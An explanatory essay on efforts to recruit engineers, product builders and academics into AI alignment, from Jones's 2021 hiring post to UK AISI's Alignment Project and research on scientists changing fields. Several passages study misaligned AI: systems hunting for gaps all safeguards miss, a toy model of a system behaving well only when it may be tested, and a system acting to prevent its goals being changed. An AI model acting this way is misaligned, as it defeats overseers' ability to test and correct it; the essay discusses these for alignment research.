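Jones opens the post by saying that anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed code change) for a major machine-learning library should apply. He explained that this meant being able, with a few weeks' work, to add a feature or fix a serious bug in a library such as PyTorch, which developers use to build neural networks. He chose this test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. When he met engineers in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a considered answer.

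### A job advertisement and a research call

Jones's post was mainly a job advertisement, though its title resembles that of Irving and Askell's 2019 essay, which was mainly a call for research. A week after posting it, Jones told a mailing list for women in machine learning that it was a "long-form pitch for the role" and linked to the vacancy.

Jones was more precise about who should apply than OpenAI's page for the 2019 essay, which had named seven broad fields. Engineers could test themselves by trying to fix a serious bug from PyTorch's public list, but psychologists had no similar way to find out whether they would be good at designing debates.

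The word "great" was much vaguer. One reader asked for a definition, and pointed out that an engineer can be great without being quick to contribute to an unfamiliar library. Jones replied that he and several others had tried hard to define the skill, but their attempts kept missing the point. He preferred a description that was too broad to one that was too narrow. That seems reasonable, since selection depended mostly on the test.

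There were also more jobs for engineers than for social scientists, for whom Gates guessed there were at most two openings a year. Jones didn't say how many engineering jobs there were, but Anthropic was advertising for security, infrastructure and research engineers, among others, and he said several other organisations were also short of engineers. He listed the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Redwood Research, a non-profit, so an engineer whom Anthropic rejected could try elsewhere.

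The 2019 essay seemed to require less retraining than the call for engineers, because it said that social scientists needed no machine learning, though that was out of date by 2022. Replying to a developer with almost no machine learning on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones estimated a few months of full-time study, provided the developer already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability. Without the mathematics it would take longer, and he couldn't say how long. But after retraining, the engineer would do much the same kind of work as before, for an employer who wanted it.

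Jones hardly had to reframe the work for engineers. Thornley had to restate the off-switch problem as one about preferences before decision theorists could work on it, whereas building a distributed system (software that runs across many machines) is the same engineering problem whatever the model is for. This similarity made recruitment easier, but it also led to the main objection to the post.

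### What readers asked

Many of the comments came from people who wanted to apply but couldn't, some because they had children or lived in another country. On LessWrong, Jones told a reader that Anthropic required people to work in person and that a remote international team was unlikely for the foreseeable future. On the Effective Altruism Forum he was more flexible, asking that people spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. He admitted that Anthropic had lost some good people because of the rule, but thought the effect on its culture had been worth it so far.

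Another reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, because most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that many of them didn't know they were wanted, that many lacked the right experience (in numerical and distributed systems more than in machine learning), and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good" engineers.

The last reason probably mattered most. One self-taught web programmer had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into the field. Redwood had recently received 500 applications for a machine-learning course with 30 places, and turned away many people it thought promising. So there was a shortage of engineers who could start at once, even though many more people were trying to enter the field. Jones had meant to write a companion post on how to get good enough to pass the test, but it proved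 much harder than he expected.

In a longer criticism, a reader warned that the question about AI and the future would select people who sounded thoughtful, and that publishing it would let applicants rehearse. Jones replied that engineers were only meant to ask themselves the question, and declined to discuss Anthropic's interviews further.

### Did the post bring anyone in?

The most direct evidence is one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The developer who had asked about retraining consulted some friends, and one of them decided to apply. It isn't clear from the comment whether Anthropic hired him. Another reader had sent the post to quite a few programmers. People who publicly credit the post with their job are hard to find, but most employees never say publicly how they heard of a vacancy.

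The post did spread through career advice. Three guides linked to it: a review of software engineering careers from February 2022, a guide to careers in technical alignment from June 2022, and a career review of technical safety research from July 2023. The last of these, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, says that strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. Jones had made the same point, but 80,000 Hours may well have heard it directly from the laboratories.

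Anthropic has kept giving the same advice. A 2025 version of its hiring page, *Join the team*, told engineers to apply as engineers because they would do much better in the interviews. The version online in November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, repeats this and adds that about half the technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. So a large share of Anthropic's technical staff were the kind of people Jones described.

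This is still weak evidence that the post worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A company growing that fast hires engineers through recruiters, referrals and its own fame, and would have done so even if Jones had written nothing. Better evidence would be a jump in good applications in the weeks after the post, or applicants' answers to a question about where they had heard of the job. Anthropic may have such records but hasn't published them.

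Engineers easily meet the test of sustained work if their jobs count as work on alignment, since Anthropic alone has employed them for five years. Critics dispute that these jobs do count.

### Great product builders

A year later Ought, which had tested factored cognition with film reviews, adapted Jones's title for its own appeal. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) cites Jones and extends the invitation to web developers, designers, product managers and founders. It argues that researchers now had concrete ideas for safer AI and needed people to turn them into working systems.

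One of the three projects the post describes was the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool for running a task as many small steps and displaying them, so that a person could see how the system reached its answer. Back-end developers were to record the steps without getting in the user's way, and front-end developers were to make an enormous, irregular diagram readable.

Another project was a software layer to record every request that Ought's programs sent to a language model. Its safety purpose was less obvious. If a slow, expensive process answered questions well by breaking them into many steps, Ought could record 1,000 or 100,000 examples and train a single model on them to give the same answers more cheaply. This is the "distillation" half of iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the iterated amplification that Irving and Askell had considered in 2019.

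Product managers would work on Elicit, Ought's research assistant, and decide, for example, whether to give users a short answer or show them how the system had produced it. Users like short answers, which save them time, but the main aim of the research was to make the reasoning visible. According to the post, too many crowd-pleasing features would slow the safety mission, while too much research would at best show that the ideas were interesting in theory.

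In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned its product Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Ought itself expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might start again if its stake in Elicit paid off. Elicit raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

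Ought's board said the new company would share its mission of using machine learning to help people reach good answers, and thought the sale was the best way to pursue it. Elicit could certainly raise more money than a charity. Its $9 million and 200,000 users show that researchers like the product, but not whether Elicit still cares if anyone can follow its reasoning. The appeal seems to have been right that product builders could find worthwhile jobs close to AI safety, though it's less clear that those jobs stayed close to it.

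### Recruiting for more capable AI

An engineer can be moved from safety work to training a larger model more easily than a psychologist who studies debate judges. The code that runs an experiment on 1,000 processors also helps to train the next model on them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Appealing to engineers to join these laboratories for the sake of safety may therefore speed up the development of more capable models, which is what makes safety urgent.

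Jones's own examples show how hard the two are to separate. As evidence that engineers do important research, he noted that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, but GPT-3 was a large advance in capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic needed "aligned" engineers. When a reader asked whether it would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the answer was yes, though such an engineer might not want to work there.

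Another commenter asked why anyone should expect the work to reduce risk overall, given the argument over whether OpenAI had increased it. The thread got stuck on whether "plausible" means the same as "possible", and nobody gave a full answer.

According to Fortune, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They also hope such models will work out how to make their successors safe.

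The trouble with the first point is that a powerful model can do more damage when it does go wrong. If an old model misbehaves in 2 tasks out of 1,000 and does $100 of damage each time, the total is $200. A newer model that misbehaves in only 1 of the 1,000 but does $1,000 of damage is more dangerous, even though it misbehaves less often. The problem with the hope about successors is that developers would have to trust a model's safety research before they had solved the problem of trusting the model.

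A better defence, close to Jones's original argument, is that somebody has to study the newest models, and the companies have them. This supports the engineer who builds tools for safety experiments much more than the one who makes training faster, but the post did not distinguish between them.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the opposite appeal in an open letter in *Transformer*. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. In it, he admits that he spent years playing down the dangers because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

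Bengio doesn't condemn people who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects the companies' argument that they must build the technology before China or a less scrupulous rival does, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

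Benton (2026) gave a similar account in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reporting that many colleagues were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. Benton was about to join METR, the organisation Barnes founded.

The colleagues' reasoning fits badly with the shortage Jones described. If great engineers are scarce, a company can't easily replace one who leaves, so leaving slows it down, whereas if replacements are easy to find, joining didn't add much. The colleagues could answer that skilled engineers are plentiful and only conscientious ones are scarce, so each departure makes the staff less careful. That may be true, but the argument works only if conscientious staff have some influence over what the company does, and Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier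 company to underinvest in safety.

Bengio's letter is also a job appeal. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it lacks time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Like Jones, Bengio has an interest in recruiting the people he addresses, which is a reason to read his appeal with some caution. The money makes his request easier to act on, because people who leave a frontier laboratory on principle still need somewhere to work.

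### Is there still a shortage?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the test in Jones's post is out of date. Many engineers who would have failed it in 2021 could now get an AI agent to fix the bug. If the bottleneck was writing and maintaining code, that bottleneck has largely gone.

Anthropic still wants engineers, though. Its current hiring page says that engineers do lots of research and have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else, and the company still uses live coding in technical interviews. That doesn't prove a shortage, because companies also advertise for people they can find easily. The number of vacancies and the time it takes to fill them would be better evidence.

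Judgement is probably still scarce, such as knowing which experiment is worth running or noticing that a good result comes from a mistake in the code. When agents produce code faster than people can read it, someone who can spot the one dangerous change becomes more valuable. Jones said in 2021 that much of what he was looking for was tacit and hard to specify, and that part of his description may have lasted better than the pull request. In 2025 a reader commented on the post to ask whether he had any updates, and the question is still unanswered.

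## What happens when the problems are written in each field's own terms and come with grants?

The UK AI Security Institute offered researchers in other disciplines money to work on alignment without leaving their universities, whereas Jones offered engineers a job much like the one they already had. In the summer of 2025, the Institute published alignment problems sorted by field and invited researchers to apply for funding to work on them. This programme, the Alignment Project, drew a large response, but a second round, promised for summer 2026, doesn't seem to have opened.

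### Why a few outside ideas might be enough

Irving explained the thinking behind the project in a keynote on 28 October 2025. Applications had closed seven weeks earlier, so he was defending the approach more than inviting proposals.

According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving's main evidence came from theoretical computer science, where a single idea has sometimes made a hopeless problem easy. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand. Then cryptographers realised that some operations, such as multiplying two large prime numbers, are easy to do and very hard to undo. With such an operation, a person can publish a key that anybody can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Irving's other example was the PCP theorem, which shows that a proof can be written so that a checker who reads only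 a few random symbols will probably notice if it is wrong. A similar method would help anyone supervising an AI system whose work is too long to read.

Irving thought such an idea might be easier to find in alignment than in a mature field, because people have tried so few approaches. But he had picked famous successes, and other problems in computer science have stayed unsolved for decades despite new ideas. The cryptographers also knew exactly what a solution had to do, while alignment researchers often don't because they are still arguing over their basic concepts.

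That is why Irving wanted them to write problems down clearly and concretely, in the language of the discipline they hoped to attract, and to state what each version captures and what it misses. Every version will miss something, because researchers make progress on hard problems by simplifying them. Economists, for example, assume perfectly rational people, and physicists joke about treating a cow as a sphere. Irving said alignment needed more spherical cows, which others could then check against real AI systems.

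Some machine-learning researchers think large neural networks are too messy for this. Irving replied that if theorists find an obstacle in a simple model, it probably exists in large networks too. His example was human feedback. Developers keep trying to automate it, but researchers still check samples of the data and the outputs by hand, so human bias still affects the result.

### Adversaria and Basinland

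Irving also argued that nobody knows what kind of problem alignment is. He borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which mathematical conjectures are true. In Algorithmica, any problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve, which would help engineers greatly but make secrets very hard to protect. In Cryptomania, strangers can exchange secrets safely over a public line. The other three worlds fall in between.

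Irving described two possible worlds for alignment. In Adversaria, training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people asked for and what they meant. In Basinland, training draws a system towards one of several stable patterns of behaviour, or basins. If developers get the system close enough to a good basin, they can make some mistakes and it will still end up there.

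Safeguards combine differently in Basinland and Adversaria. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of failures. In Basinland the misses are independent, so only 1 failure in 1,000 gets past all three. In Adversaria the system looks for whatever all three miss, so a developer who relies on the 1 in 1,000 figure will be overconfident.

Different recruits would also be useful in each world. Cryptographers and complexity theorists are used to proving that no opponent can succeed, and Adversaria calls for that kind of proof. A physicist who can predict where a training process will settle would be more useful in Basinland. UK AISI funded both kinds of researcher, so it didn't have to guess which world was the real one. Irving thought the most robust bets were methods that would help in either world, such as some kinds of interpretability research.

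The comparison with Impagliazzo is fairly loose. His worlds depend on mathematical statements that are true or false whatever anyone does, whereas Irving thinks the way developers train and deploy AI may determine which world they are in. Nobody has yet found a question whose answer would show which one it is. But the distinction is useful to a newcomer, who can ask whether a proposed safety method would still work if the system were trying to defeat it.

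### The lists

UK AISI posted its lists at the start of August 2025; the economists' list, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), went up on 1 August. *Our priority research areas* advises readers to click ahead to their own field instead of reading from the beginning. Most entries have a short summary, a reason the problem matters, some subproblems and a few papers to start with, whereas Wei Dai's list for philosophers had entries of two words.

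The Alignment Project explained on LessWrong that some lists were longer because they covered subjects its teams and collaborators had worked on, and that many of the questions were therefore about scalable oversight and debate. The first subproblem in the economics list is also about what an AI system with its own aims would choose to reveal in a debate. This emphasis was probably unavoidable, since people can only translate problems they understand. Applicants could propose other work, but a fund looking for new approaches had still devoted many of its questions to debate, a method its chief scientist had helped invent in 2018.

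### Complexity theory: a weak checker and a strong liar

Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a version of scalable oversight in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

A verifier can learn a lot this way. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If they don't, the friend has to guess, and will be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. So after 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

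UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats the advanced AI system as the prover and a person or a weaker model as the verifier. A result would be a theorem showing that some procedure makes honesty the best strategy, or that no procedure of a certain kind can. Several subproblems concern prover-estimator debate, a 2025 method in which one system assigns probabilities to another's claims. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable, and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

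Another subproblem is about making arguments less fragile. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and collapses if any of them is wrong. If the evidence for each step is 99% reliable, the whole argument holds up with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

Now suppose there are three independent pieces of evidence for each step, each 99% reliable, and the estimator goes with the majority. A step then fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

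3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the whole argument holds up about 99.4% of the time. Engineers use the same trick to get reliable results from unreliable components. UK AISI would like a similar theorem for arguments in ordinary language.

That calculation assumes the three pieces of evidence are independent. If they all come from the same flawed dataset, the argument is back at 82%, but the estimate stays at 99.4%. UK AISI lists independence as a separate research problem and points out that human judges tend to share biases. It also acknowledges that the existing theorems assume everybody knows which steps are fragile, which is unrealistic for a debate in words.

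The restatement also leaves out training. A theorem about equilibrium describes what happens when every player has found its best strategy, which a neural network may never do in training. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, has said that a method like debate is useless if the safe equilibrium can't be reached in practice.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy collapses after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on current models therefore can't show what would happen in a very long argument between much more capable systems, but a theorist can model one.

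### Economic theory: an agent with unknown options

A safety method should work even if an AI system does something its developers never thought of. Carlier and Davidson had found that few economists' models cover this case, but UK AISI's economics list starts from one that does, a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll.

Suppose an employer knows of one thing a worker could do, which costs the worker 20 in effort and produces 100. The worker may have other options, but the employer knows nothing about them. The employer offers the worker a share, s, of whatever they produce. The worker can always get 100s − 20 by doing the known thing, so they will only do something else if it pays at least as well. Effort can't cost less than nothing, so whatever they choose must produce an average output y for which

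s × y ≥ 100s − 20, which means y ≥ 100 − 20/s.

If the worker gets half, they will produce at least 60 and the employer will keep at least 30, whatever the unknown options are. Giving the worker about 45% guarantees the employer slightly more. Carroll proved that in this kind of situation, a more complicated contract cannot guarantee the employer more than the best simple share does.

The proof assumes that the worker can't do serious damage. Suppose one hidden option takes no effort, has a 90% chance of producing 100, and has a 10% chance of costing the employer 10,000. A worker who gets half the output and doesn't pay for damage can expect 45 from this option, compared with 30 from the known one, and will take it. The employer can expect 45 − 1,000, a loss of 955.

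UK AISI asks what arrangement is best when such actions are possible, given that reducing the chance of harm may also make the system less useful. This is the kind of problem the LessWrong author had wanted for economists, one they could work on without any machine learning.

This is harder than it looks, though, because Carroll judges a contract by its worst possible outcome. If that outcome is a catastrophe under every contract, the only advice left is not to hire anyone. To say more, the economist has to make assumptions that economic theory can't supply, about how likely the harmful actions are or which of them a safeguard can block.

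The restatement also has the usual weakness of comparing an AI system to an employee, which is that training changes the system's goals. UK AISI notes elsewhere in the list that a system with this information may act to prevent the change. An answer to the contract problem would therefore be more useful for a finished system than for one still in training. For background, UK AISI recommends Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of rewards with incomplete contracts.

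### Cognitive science: whose rating should count

The third problem, from the malpractice example, is that a model learns from raters' mistakes. UK AISI restates this as a design question in its cognitive science list, asking how developers should collect and combine judgements from raters who know less than the model, but may have AI assistants to help them, so that the model turns out well.

The first of eight subproblems is whether to give more weight to raters who are more confident. Suppose three people judge an answer independently, and one of them is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 79% of the time, so it would be better to follow the best rater alone. If that rater is also the most confident, developers can identify them without knowing which answers are correct.

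But confidence can mislead. The most confident rater might be right only 50% of the time when a majority vote would be right 60% of the time. A psychologist would therefore first need to find out how well raters' confidence matches their accuracy when they judge AI outputs. The full result would be an experiment showing that a model trained on weighted ratings gives better answers than one trained on ordinary ratings.

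A psychologist would need help from engineers for the second half, but the first half is ordinary psychology. UK AISI emphasizes this by separating its engineering goals from scientific questions that are interesting in themselves. It suggests that representative democracy poses the same problem, because voters supervise people who usually know more about government than they do. Gates had complained that the debate experiments sounded dull to someone who went into psychology to understand people, and this version offers such a person more.

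UK AISI credits Irving and Askell's 2019 essay with inspiring the eight subproblems, and some clearly correspond to questions in the essay. The question of whether groups judge better than individuals becomes two, one about pooling ratings and one about letting raters confer before they rate. The question of how to identify good judges becomes one about giving less weight to raters who misjudge their own accuracy. The new questions mostly reflect improvements in AI models. For example, UK AISI asks whether raters ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically, and what they should ask the model if they can question it.

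Debate, the subject of the whole essay, is now the last of the eight. A separate part of the list covers testing oversight methods on people. In it, UK AISI proposes using people in place of machines only where language models can't yet carry out the method.

That part also contains a question on which UK AISI knew of no earlier work. UK AISI wants experiments on whether small changes in what people see lead to large changes in the outcome of an oversight method. Complexity theorists have to assume stability of this kind in their proofs, and psychologists could test whether it holds for people. Irving had said he wanted the project to act as glue between fields, and this question is the best example of that in the three lists.

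The restatement assumes that every output has a true quality that somebody could in theory know. That suits code, which either works or doesn't. It leaves out questions on which people would still disagree after long reflection. Irving and Askell had discussed such questions at length, and the organisers of the 2026 cognitive science workshop raised them again. The restatement also leaves out how the model would respond. If confident ratings count for more, a model in training has more to gain from making raters feel confident.

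All three restatements share the idea that the aim is to get AI systems to do what people want, and a reader of the keynote's write-up objected to it. The reader argued that parents don't want lifelong obedience from their children, and that people should think about their future relationship with AI in the same way. This may be a good objection to the long-term goal, but it doesn't remove the three problems, because people who wanted a good relationship with an AI system would still need to know whether it was telling them the truth.

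### Who applied

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) invited applications from people who were "just beginning to explore" AI alignment, and from fields whose members might never have considered it. Applications were open from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Besides money, successful applicants could get computing credits and regular advice from a member of UK AISI's alignment team.

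Ord said philosophers lacked a credible sign that people in AI wanted the work, and the grants gave applicants one. Newcomers could also ask the adviser when they didn't understand the problem.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed them. It funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The funded projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

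The timetable favoured people who already had an idea. Someone who had never thought about alignment had only six weeks to find a problem, understand it and propose a way to solve it. The first application was shorter than the full proposal, though, and the help after shortlisting probably mattered most to newcomers.

### Who got the money

UK AISI says the 60 projects cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but its announcement describes three of them and doesn't give a breakdown by discipline. Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E) and the Toulouse School of Economics have publicised three more between them, in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

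| Researchers | Field | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | AI research | A safer design for AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economics | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Economics | How people should deal with AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics | Making the outcome of training more predictable |
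| Benjamin Van Roy | Management science and engineering | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system |
| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy | Statistics and engineering | What data a system needs to reflect people's honest preferences |

Six projects out of 60 are too few to show the proportions, especially since publicists chose them. But economists lead two of the six, which suggests the economics list reached the people it was meant for. None of the six comes from cognitive science. The project on honest preferences is the closest to that field's list, and a statistician leads it.

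UK AISI wrote its economics list in the field's own terms. Two of the headings are "Information Design" and "(Robust) Mechanism Design", and under each it cites a paper by Bergemann, of Yale, and Morris, of MIT, who would have recognised the questions immediately. The list may not be why they applied, though. Morris, at least, was already close enough to the subject to comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter about AI agents.

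In their project, they will study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study what they call memory design. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with a worker.

A simple example shows why forgetting might help with alignment. Suppose a system gains 1 point whenever it gets away with misbehaving, and loses 20 if it misbehaves during a test. It faces ten identical tasks, the first of which is the test. If it remembers how many tasks it has done, it behaves well on the first and badly on the other nine. If it can't remember, then as far as it can tell, each task has a 1 in 10 chance of being the test. Misbehaving then brings an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 2, so the system behaves well every time. In practice it might find other clues about which task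 is the test, and a system that forgets everything isn't much use for long projects. Economists are well equipped to analyse that sort of trade-off.

The Stanford physicists' project fits Irving's Basinland. Developers train a neural network with an optimiser, a program that adjusts the network step by step until it performs well. Many different networks would usually perform well, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will find. Silverstein and a colleague, Bruno De Luca, had developed an optimiser that behaves like a physical system that conserves energy, so its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The new project will test whether this optimiser works on large models and whether researchers can use it to steer training away from misaligned solutions. The physicists already understood energy conservation and could start with a tool they had built.

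LawZero, on the other hand, was hardly new to alignment, and its founder, Bengio, is also one of the fund's seven expert advisers.

### Was £27 million the fund or the awards?

The project started with just over £15 million, already a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. But in November 2025 Irving posted that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that he was £13 million to £17 million short.

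New backers then contributed £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million. In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both described this as the money available. By August, the home page of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed it as the amount awarded in the first round.

Both descriptions can be right if the first round used up nearly all the money. The average grant would then be about £450,000, which is plausible because individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

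### The second round

In February 2026 UK AISI announced that the next round would open that summer. By August it said that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It gave no reason, but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

Meanwhile, Irving and several others who had run the project had left the alignment team to start Resolution. The grantees had been counting on that team for advice. Resolution has far more money than the fund did. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.) A small part of the base is for grants to outside researchers.

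Resolution is less welcoming to newcomers, because it wants experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers and have asked for ideas about how to avoid that.

They are also counting on AI systems to do much of the work. In 2026 an AI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Resolution took this as a sign that automated research on alignment theory was becoming possible. Automated research makes a list of clear problems more valuable, because clearer problems are easier for a machine to work on. A request for a proof or a counterexample is about as clear as a problem can be.

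Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that people are still better at it than AI. UK AISI's complexity list includes some questions of this kind, such as whether the current definition of a stable argument is the right one. Recruits from other disciplines may now be more useful for those questions than for the well-posed ones that Irving thought would attract them.

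### What the applications can't show

UK AISI listed no results from the first round on the project's home page in August 2026, six months after announcing the awards, but most research takes longer than that.

Until there are results, the main evidence is the number of applications, which is easy to over-interpret. Applications came from 466 institutions, which suggests that the call reached well beyond the few places where people already work on alignment. But some applicants from institutions new to the subject may have worked on it before. UK AISI hasn't published how many of the 800 applicants had, and Bengio, Dworczak and Smolin, who are among the few awardees whose names are easy to find, all had.

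Some applicants were probably looking for money more than a new subject. Academics often adapt their existing work to fit a new grant, which looks the same from outside as a change of direction. Silverstein's optimiser may still be useful for alignment even if she never thinks of herself as an alignment researcher. But a discipline's interest could disappear as quickly as it came if it arrived this way.

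The sustained-work test could mislead here too, because a three-year grant pays for the posts and the papers whether or not anyone would choose to stay. It would be more informative to know how many of the 60 teams had never published on alignment before 2025, and how many of those still publish on it a year or two after the grants end.

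## What does research on scientists changing fields suggest about such appeals?

Economists who study science have found that it takes a lot of money to get researchers to change topics even slightly, and that their work tends to have less influence after a big change. None of this research is about alignment, but it gives some idea of how much an appeal can achieve and how to tell whether it worked.

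### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, lets most applicants choose their own topic. It also sets aside money for topics it has picked and issues calls for research on them, much as the Alignment Project did. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate what it costs to get scientists to change direction.

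Myers needed to know who could have applied as well as who did, so the analysis covers about 140,000 scientists and 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. About one in 1,800 of those pairs resulted in an application.

An algorithm scored how similar the text of each call was to the scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to topics that few other documents mention. Other things being equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to the score.

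Scientists also avoid crowded competitions, and calls that offer more money attract more applicants. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals each scientist would have expected and held that number constant. Without this step, the estimated effect of money was too small.

The main result is that scientists would take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work only if they expected about four times as much NIH funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post with the abstract of an early draft, puts the price at an extra $1 million a year.

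One standard deviation isn't far. In one of Myers's illustrations, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and the likely next projects include a dengue vaccine and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. In another, an economist studies drug companies, and all the likely next projects are about drug companies too.

An economist who moved from drug companies to AI training would go much further. If every standard deviation multiplied the price by four, a move of two standard deviations would cost 16 times as much and a move of three would cost 64 times as much, though the NIH data don't show that the price keeps rising at that rate. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call raised a scientist's chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile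 did.

These figures may be too high for other kinds of research. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, and a philosopher changing fields has no such equipment to replace. NIH staff also told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in what they funded. Scientists may have been avoiding those topics for other reasons, in which case some of the money compensated them for working on an unattractive topic rather than for changing direction.

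It is also unclear how long the change lasts. According to the American Council on Science and Health's summary of the draft, many researchers went back to their earlier interests when the grant ended. But Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used millions of papers and patents to study how changing fields affects the work itself. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier ones by comparing the journals cited in each. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap.

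The score is one minus the cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. Suppose an economist has always cited two journals, A and B, equally often. A new paper that cites A, B and a machine-learning journal, C, equally often has a score of

1 − 2 / (√2 × √3) ≈ 0.18.

A paper that cites A once and C three times has a score of about 0.78.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Roughly 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached that level, compared with roughly 2% of those furthest away. Evaluator 1, Kao and Reinstein (2025) note in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, a review of the working paper, that the decline holds across different researchers.

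Researchers may change subject because their old work is going badly, in which case they would have written weaker papers anyway. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by studying events outside a researcher's control. They found the penalty both when retractions pushed researchers away from subjects they had been working on and when COVID-19 drew researchers into a new one.

Evaluator 1 (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, also wrote that the working paper said too little about the benefits of changing subject, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. A surprising paper may take longer to collect citations. The evaluator questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. That choice matters for alignment because a researcher can take up a new question and still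 cite the same journals.

### Proposals that cross fields

A recruit who stays at a university may also have to persuade a general research funder to pay for the work. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals, funded and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years.

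Applicants had to describe each proposal with one or more of 1,238 research codes and give each code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues scored the proposals with a formula that biologists use to measure the diversity of species. A proposal scores higher if it divides its effort evenly between fields and if those fields are far apart, so a project in biology and art scores higher than one in biochemistry and genetics. The score, d, runs from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mix of very distant ones. The fitted chance of success is

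1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × d)).

A proposal in one field had about a 20.5% chance of being funded, compared with 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary kind. The difference remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the main research field, the number of investigators and the type of university.

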